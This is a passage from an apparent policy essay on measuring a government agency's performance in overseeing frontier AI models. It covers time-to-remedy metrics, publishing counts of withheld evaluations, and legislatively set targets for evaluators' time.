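Time to action is the easiest figure to get wrong. Suppose an agency opens 100 discrimination cases in January, settles 10 within a month and never touches the other 90. The average time for completed cases is under a month, but only 10% of all cases reached a decision within 90 days. The second figure is a much better measure of the agency's performance. For frontier models, the clock should run from when the agency first learns of a dangerous ability until it orders a remedy or formally decides that none is necessary.

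Some evaluations must stay secret, but an agency can still publish how many it finished, on which broad subjects, and how many it withheld. A sudden change in those counts would be informative. Without these counts, the members of Congress who asked why the US center's reports had stopped could not tell how much testing continued.

None of these figures shows how much each mission deserves. Biber points out that an agency sometimes neglects a goal because Congress accepts this, in which case the agency is following instructions. An auditor should therefore compare the figures with a target that legislators have set in advance, such as a minimum share of evaluators' time for each mission. Legislators can change the target by public vote after a disaster or an election.
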